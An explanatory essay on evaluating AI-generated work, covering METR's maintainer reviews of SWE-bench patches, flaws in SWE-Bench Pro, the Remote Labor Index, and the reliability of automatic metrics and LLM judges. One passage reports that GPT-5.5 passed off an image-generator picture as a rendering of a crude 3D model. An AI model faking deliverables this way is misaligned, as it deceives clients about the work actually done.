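In March 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of what the projects' maintainers think of patches like these. It had four active maintainers review 296 patches that AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (which builds documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and four from Anthropic, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 2024 to Claude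 Sonnet 4.5 of 2025.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed the patch as they would any proposed change, without being told who or what had written it. They accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it came to one they would merge.

METR's main analysis used maintainers' decisions only for patches that had passed the tests, and counted every patch that had failed as a rejection. That would be unfair if good patches often failed the tests. As a check, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. Correcting for the observed rate hardly changed the results.

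Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR needed to know how often they would accept work that was good enough. It mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had really merged at the time. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR used this human baseline to adjust the models' scores:

adjusted merge rate = share of the model's patches merged / 0.68

If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of issues, the model's adjusted rate is 50%. The test scores need no such adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

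The models' patches passed the tests for between 30 and 63 of the 95 issues. On average, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward (standard error 2.7). These figures imply that maintainers accepted about 37% of the patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. Even after adjusting for the human baseline, roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged.

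The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error bars don't include that uncertainty. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. At those extremes, the average gap would still be about 17 or 30 points. The gap also appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

Maintainers may have rejected some human patches over final details. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, but on average rated them 90% of the way to a mergeable change. METR therefore tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

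Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

- **Code quality.** The patch was too long, badly styled or out of line with the project's conventions.
- **Damage elsewhere.** It fixed the issue but broke other code.
- **Core functionality.** It did not properly fix the issue, or it contained bugs.

Better tests could have caught the last two. Poor style is different, because a program can behave perfectly and still be hard to read or change. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also flagged more of its passing patches for faulty core functionality. Claude Opus 4 gained little in accepted patches, though many of its attempts that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially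 weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

So patches that failed the tests were rarely accepted, but many that passed were also rejected. The programmers in Dibia's study saw value in many failing programs, but they were rating short functions as starting points. A maintainer is responsible for the code after it is merged, so a partly correct patch isn't ready to merge even if it would save a colleague some typing.

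METR lists several reasons for caution. The study does not show that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code, because they had one attempt, while a human contributor normally revises the patch after comments. Better instructions about a project's conventions might have fixed many of the quality problems. In ordinary projects, maintainers merge a larger share of most agents' pull requests, but there people choose the tasks and can ask for changes. Newer models may do better than the five in the study.

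The reviews were also not fully realistic, because the issues were old and the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. The maintainers may have recognised some human patches, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse. However, METR told them not to demand new tests with each patch, which helped the models because their patches would often have failed that requirement.

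The study is weak evidence on whether the gap between test scores and merge rates is growing. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn the gap narrowed.

### Tests that reject good solutions

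METR's maintainers mostly found tests that were too lenient. Tests can also be too strict, which makes them rather like an overlap score. Suppose the person who fixed `spread` also made it stop with the message "empty list" when given no numbers, and wrote a test for that exact wording. If the issue never mentioned the message, a correct patch that says "no numbers given" will fail.

Epoch AI tells models not to change the tests, which helps keep the benchmark from rejecting reasonable code. Without that instruction, a model might rename a function or return its results in a different structure, and its code would then fail the benchmark's original tests.

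OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* shows how common faulty tests can be. OpenAI had decided that SWE-bench Verified no longer gave a meaningful signal because its design had faults and models had been exposed to its problems. It recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The highest pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too.

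An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task by running the code, and a researcher made the final decision. They found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

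Some tests enforced details that the instructions didn't specify, so they rejected many working solutions. Some instructions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably have inferred, or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this last fault as the main one for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents chose it for only 4.1%.

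These errors do not simply cancel out. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks could score at most 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps because the tests were lax, or because it guessed an unstated detail or had seen the original solution. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

The cause is similar to the one for news summaries, whose references were written for other purposes. Programmers write tests to check one change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, not to define every acceptable solution. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks for testing models. It sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in how they are scored, but its audit found faults in both directions.

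### Paid work judged against a professional's

Many jobs have no unit tests because no program can check, for example, whether a logo suits a company or an animated advertisement looks professional. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had people judge such work by the standard of a paying client.

The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought samples of past work from freelancers and collected a few more from elsewhere. The set has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Each consists of the client's brief, the files the freelancer needed, and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost over $10,000.

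An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Evaluators then compare the two and choose one of three grades:

1. The agent's work is worse than the professional's, to the point that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets that standard and is better overall.

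The automation rate is the share of projects graded 2 or 3. The freelancer's work serves as a reference, as a human summary does for ROUGE, but the evaluators use it to judge quality and do not reward similarity to it.

To tell apart agents that fail nearly everything, evaluators also compare two agents' work on the same project. The researchers turn these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives the odds of winning:

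P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

An agent with an Elo rating 400 points higher than another's should win ten out of eleven comparisons between them. Newer models had higher ratings than older ones even when almost none of their work was good enough to sell.

When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The most common faults in failed projects were poor quality (45.6%), incomplete work (35.7%) and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files (17.6%). Some projects had more than one fault. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

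Scores have since risen quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates this update to July and gives the figure as 16.1%. The newest results are in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, where that model scored 41.3%, or about 99 of 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8% and the previous version, Fable 5.1, 17.9%.

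Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from giving the agents more resources. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. For the 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 up to $150 and 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it found nothing more to fix. The comparison therefore measures the effect of these resources as well as the models, although clients would care only about the finished work.

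Expert judgement also has weaknesses. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, using majority votes of three people. That figure is not very informative when almost everything fails, because two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree on 95% of them. Agreement will be more informative at current scores, where evaluators accept a substantial share of the work.

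The index also has no human baseline like METR's. Evaluators compare an agent's work with the professional's, but they don't compare a second professional's work with the first's. Skilled designers differ in taste, so a second one would surely not match the first on every project. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their projects had already merged. The 41.3% is therefore best compared with a human score that is unknown but below 100%.

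The evaluators' judgments aren't a direct record of acceptance either. They imagine a reasonable client, but a real one might take a slightly worse logo for a tenth of the price, or ask for changes first. The projects exclude work that requires talking to the client. Real clients can also be fooled. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model. The model itself was crude and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

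Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the points on the graders' checklists. In a later round that included Fable 5.2, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* (2026). Models must find the background for these tasks themselves, while the Remote Labor Index supplies every file a project needs, which may explain part of the difference from the 41.3%.

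Checklists can also overrate work. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed ones but dropped them because a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. They instead asked whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

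## Automatic judges, and how to check a metric against people

Expert reviews like METR's take hours of skilled work, so developers want a score that a computer can produce in seconds. Newer automatic metrics compare meanings, imitate human ratings, or use a large language model's grade instead of depending on exact word matches. They correct some of the faults of BLEU and ROUGE, but developers still have to check them against the judgments of the people who will use the text.

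### How the replacements produce a score

BERTScore represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the word and its context. Words with similar uses get similar lists. The software measures the similarity s of two words by the cosine of the angle between their lists, then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. For a candidate of m words and a reference of n words:

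precision = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j)

recall = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ s(i, j)

For translation, *BERTScore* (2019) recommends combining the two into an F1 score.

Suppose the reference is "Profits rose sharply", and similarity is 1 for identical words and 0.9 for "rose" and "climbed". "Profits climbed sharply" then has a BERTScore precision of 2.9/3, or 0.97, compared with 0.67 on ROUGE-1. But "fell" appears in similar contexts to "rose". If their similarity is 0.8, the false sentence "Profits fell sharply" still gets 0.93. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of automatic metrics, warns that embeddings can also make a sentence and its negation look alike, so BERTScore would probably still give the dangerous aspirin instruction a high score.

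A learned metric is a model trained to predict human ratings. COMET combines embeddings of the source text, the translation and the reference, while COMETKiwi omits the reference. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, by Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, describes MetricX-25, which adapts Google's Gemma 3 language model using ratings from past WMT translation contests. Such a metric can learn that a wrong number matters more than a synonym if the raters in its training data penalised wrong numbers.

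An LLM judge needs no special training. Its prompt contains the text, the grading instructions and often the source or a reference, and the model replies with a grade. Some researchers instead read the probability P(r) that the model assigns to each possible grade r and compute

score = Σ r × P(r)

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to grades 3, 4 and 5, the score is the weighted average of the grades, 4.1. Other judges list the errors before grading, so developers can see why a text lost points.

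| Why overlap scores mislead | BERTScore | Learned metric | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good text uses different words | Mostly solved | Mostly solved | Mostly solved |
| One word reverses the meaning | Remains | Depends on the training ratings | Depends on whether the model detects it |
| The reference is faulty | Remains | Solved in versions without a reference | Solved if the prompt has no reference |
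| Readers have different purposes | Remains | Remains | Reduced if the prompt states the purpose |

### Agreement with people on translations

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports how closely automatic metrics followed WMT's human ratings in 2025. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent's Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces the main results for 2026.

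For whole systems, both contests measured how often a metric ranked two systems in the same order as people did, with credit for matching the certainty of the human ranking. For single outputs, the 2025 contest counted how often a metric's scores and a human rater's gave the same result for two translations of one text. A tie was a separate result, so guessing would score below 50%. The 2026 contest correlated differences in metric scores with differences in human scores, so the columns are not comparable.

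| Metric | 2025, single outputs | 2025, systems | 2026, single outputs | 2026, systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU on word pieces | 0.551 | 0.784 | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| ChrF | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.770 | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.709 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.530 | 0.711 | – | – |
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1 in 2025, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026) | 0.489 | 0.849 | 0.736 | 0.924 |

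In 2025, GPT-4.1 was the best judge of whole systems but did worse than BLEU on single translations. It also did slightly worse than a control metric that used only the translation, without the source or the reference (0.494). Coarse grading may have contributed, since a judge that gives two translations the same round number cannot rank them. Lavie and colleagues were surprised that overlap metrics did so well. They note that the texts were longer, deliberately harder and in more varied languages than before, but they could not identify the cause.

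By 2026, newer LLM judges led on both measures. ChrF still ordered systems better than BERTScore or COMET-22 did.

Learned metrics also become less reliable when developers tune translation systems to score higher on them. When such systems were removed from the 2025 data, COMET-22's system-level score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while ChrF's hardly changed (0.789 to 0.786). Researchers have measured the same over-optimisation with reward models.

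Other recent studies also give mixed results. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that MetricX and COMET agreed with people much better than overlap metrics, although their developers had not tuned them on Esperanto. BLEU's agreement with people was close to random for translations from Spanish into Esperanto. But *In the Blind* (2026) tested three learned metrics on the 2025 contest data, and each picked the translation that people preferred only 56% to 58% of the time.

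People don't agree much about single translations either. The Hunyuan Team asked ten professional annotators to score 651 translations between Chinese and English, and compared their scores with those of TransRubric, its own LLM judge. English translation experts revised the annotators' scores and averaged them to produce the reference scores. Measured against these, TransRubric picked the better of two translations 59.9% of the time. The annotators did so 54.7% of the time on average, even though the reference was based on their own scores.

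TransRubric's scores for one translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs, compared with 15.6 for the ten annotators' scores. *Hy-MT3* presents this as evidence that the judge is more consistent, but it compares one judge's variation across repeated runs with differences among ten people, who may disagree for good reasons. Tencent also uses TransRubric to rank its own translation models against competitors'.

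### Whose judgement the metric matches

A judge's agreement with people can depend almost entirely on which people the researcher asked. SummEval has ratings of the same 1,600 summaries from three experts and five crowd workers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, scored all the summaries with Qwen2.5 models of six sizes and computed the output-level correlation with each group's ratings.

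The largest model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality rated, and at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. As the model grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowd stayed near zero. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the model's scores did, so a better judge would not have agreed more closely with the crowd.

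Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers were not answering at random. But their ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so a developer who wants to rank summarisers would learn little from them. Narayanan could not establish why the ratings varied this way. The experts had rated in two rounds and seen each other's scores before the second, so the groups differed in procedure as well as expertise.

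Results vary in other fields too. Across 13 healthcare studies, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between LLM judges and experts from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three LLM judges agreed with each other, but their scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average ratings of three human annotators. Most human ratings were near the top of the scale, which limits how high these correlations can be.

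### Documentation and answers to questions

De Souza, Nikolaev and Koponen (2025), in *Generative AI for Technical Writing*, compared an LLM judge with overlap metrics on software documentation. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B wrote 72 responses to 12 prompts, using Nokia's product documentation. A professional technical writer scored each response by starting at 1 and deducting points for each error, from 0.25 if it caused no serious confusion to 0.75 if it could harm the company's image. GPT-4 also graded each response for correctness against the documentation.

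The researchers then estimated a network of links between all the scores. A link's weight shows how closely two scores move together when the others are held constant.

| Automatic score | Link with the writer's rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's correctness grade | 0.27 |
| Share of the reference's words in the response | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.13 |
| BLEU | −0.33 |

The writer's ratings followed GPT-4's grades more closely than they followed ROUGE-L, but 0.27 is a weak to moderate link. BLEU's negative weight is larger in size, so anyone using BLEU to measure quality would have been misled. The negative weight doesn't prove that responses with higher BLEU scores were worse, because the calculation also accounted for ROUGE and the other overlap scores.

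GPT-4's grades were also crude. It gave almost every response 0.25 or 0.75 and never used 0.5. The writer gave 1.0 to one response with working code, but GPT-4 gave it 0.25 for leaving out a prerequisite that was in the reference. The writer thought a direct answer didn't need it. The study had only one human rater, and GPT-4 had also written a third of the responses it judged. Both the writer and GPT-4 rated GPT-4's responses highest, so the data can't show whether GPT-4 favoured its own work.

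A practitioner's blog post, *When LLM-as-Judge Metrics and User Preferences Diverge*, describes a similar problem from 2025, in which an automatic correctness score rated only 55% of a system's answers correct, yet users preferred the system more than 70% of the time. The score compared the facts in each answer with those in an expert's reference and counted every additional fact as an error. If the reference has two facts and an answer gives both plus three other true ones, recall is 2/2 but precision is 2/5, for an F1 of 0.57. The score used an LLM instead of exact word matching, but it still penalized answers for saying more than the reference, as ROUGE does.

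The team changed the judge to sort answers into four groups: equivalent to the reference, consistent with less detail, consistent with more detail, and in disagreement. By this measure, the system's accuracy was 78%. The post gives no sample sizes, and the two original figures could differ even with a perfect metric, because the 55% score describes answers on their own while the preference rate compares the system with an alternative. The explanation of the penalty is therefore more useful than the size of the gap.

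### Biases of LLM judges

A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time may be less useful than that figure suggests. As with the Remote Labor Index's evaluators, some of the agreement may be chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0, however often people agree with it.

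*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences. The judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but with two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would still give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the remaining gap is probably because the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that in the original MT-Bench study, two people agreed on about 81% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included.

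Judges can also favour an answer because of its position. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 62.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost exactly even. The two biased judges gave nearly the same verdicts when retested, so checking only for consistency would have missed the bias. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of it.

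Earlier studies found that judges strongly favoured longer answers. In the 2026 test, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. That is encouraging, but the test used only one prompt. Developers can check their own judge by seeing whether length alone predicts its verdicts.

Judges may also favour text in their own style. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites research in which LLM evaluators tended to favour their own output, and adds that studies of literary translation rarely check for this. Using a judge from a different developer reduces this risk, though models trained on similar text may favour similar styles. The paper also cites evidence that judges may penalise creative solutions.

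### Testing a metric on accept-or-reject decisions

A developer can check any metric, from BLEU to the newest judge, in the same way:

1. Take a random sample of real inputs and generate outputs with the systems under test.
2. Add human-written work for the same inputs.
3. Hide who or what wrote each text, along with the metric's scores, and shuffle the order.
4. Ask people who would normally receive such texts whether they would use each one as it stands, use it after editing, or reject it.
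5. Have a second person judge some of the same outputs.
6. Score every output with the metric and compare the scores of accepted and rejected outputs.

The human-written work provides a baseline, as in METR's study. The second opinions show the best any metric could do, since no score can match two people who disagree. Hiding the source matters because people's attitudes to AI writing can differ from their reactions to the text itself. Hiding it usually works, because people on average can't reliably tell AI-generated content from human work, according to the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026).

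The wording of the question can change the result. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared six ways of asking people about the same eight texts, written by four language models. Each of the twenty participants used one of four methods: rating texts on a five-point scale, choosing between two texts, picking the best and worst of four, or saying yes or no to whether a text met a criterion. All could also comment in writing and in an interview.

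GPT-4 came first overall with every method and Mistral 7B last, but Luminous Base came second when people chose between pairs, and Llama 2 came second when they picked the best and worst. Only five people used each method, so some of the differences may reflect the participants and not the method. Their comments suggest that the method mattered too. People who compared pairs found it tedious, and some skimmed the texts. Across all methods, 45% of participants struggled to decide whether a text was "honest". A reliable comparison of the four models would cost an estimated €169 with ratings and €3,673 with pairs.

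Ratings are cheaper, but a developer who cares about acceptance should ask about acceptance, even if another question gives more consistent answers.

To summarise the last step in one number, pair every accepted output with every rejected one and count how often the accepted output has the higher score:

win rate = (pairs won + ½ × pairs tied) / (accepted outputs × rejected outputs)

Suppose the accepted outputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the rejected ones 0.7 and 0.4. The accepted output scores higher in four of the six accepted-rejected pairs, a win rate of 0.67. A useless metric would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

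The developer should also compute the win rate using only pairs for the same input. If people accept most summaries of short articles, and those summaries also get higher ROUGE scores, ROUGE will have a high win rate overall even if it doesn't score good summaries of an article above bad ones. Text length is a useful baseline, because a metric that does no better than length adds little.

### How much the numbers can vary

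The usual way to find a correlation's 95% confidence interval is to convert r to a quantity z whose error is easier to calculate:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a margin of 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.9 across five systems, z is 1.47 and the margin is 1.39, so z lies between 0.09 and 2.86. Converting back gives an interval of about 0.09 to 0.99 for the correlation. With 50 systems, the interval would be 0.83 to 0.94.

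For an acceptance rate p based on n outputs, the margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If people accept 70 of 100 outputs, the margin of error is 9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many outputs. If people accept 70 of 100 outputs from one system and 60 of 100 from another, the 10-point difference has a margin of 13 points, so the second system may be just as good. Testing both systems on the same inputs usually narrows the margin. Decisions by the same person or about the same input tend to be alike, so the true uncertainty is larger than these margins.

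### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines human decisions with automatic scores. An automatic judge grades a large set of outputs, people grade a small random sample, and the sample shows how far the judge is off.

In this invented example, a judge accepts 80% of 5,000 outputs. People and the judge then both grade another 200 outputs, chosen at random from the same source.

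| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| People accept | 126 | 6 |
| People reject | 30 | 38 |

People accepted 66% of these outputs and the judge accepted 78%, so the judge is 12 points too generous. Subtracting 12 from 80 gives an estimated acceptance rate of 68%. The general formula is

estimate = λ × (judge's average on the large set) + (people's average on the sample − λ × judge's average on the sample)

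where λ sets how much weight the judge gets. At λ = 0 the formula ignores the judge, and at λ = 1 it gives the 68% above. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, because the judge's average is the same in both sets apart from chance. Whatever error the judge adds through the large set, the sample subtracts again.

The best λ depends on how closely the judge's scores follow people's. Here it is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 67% with a margin of 5.4 points. The 200 human decisions alone would give 66% with a margin of 6.6 points, and matching the smaller margin without the judge would take about 300 human decisions.

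Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the method to comparisons between two translation systems and tested it on six WMT datasets. They show that when the automatically scored set is much larger than the human sample,

share of human decisions saved ≈ (correlation between metric and human scores)²

When comparing two systems, the relevant correlation is between the metric's score difference and the human score difference on each input. A metric with a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the number of human decisions needed by 81%, one with 0.5 by 25%, and one with 0.3 by only 9%. Even a metric that correlates negatively with human judgement can help, because λ can be negative. An overlap score can therefore reduce the amount of human evaluation needed even if it is too biased to trust on its own.

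The correction applies to averages, so an editor can't use it to decide whether a particular draft is acceptable. It also needs a random sample, so logs of suggestions that had already passed a filter would not do. If developers then tune their system against the judge, they need a new sample of human judgments, since the judge's errors will probably change.
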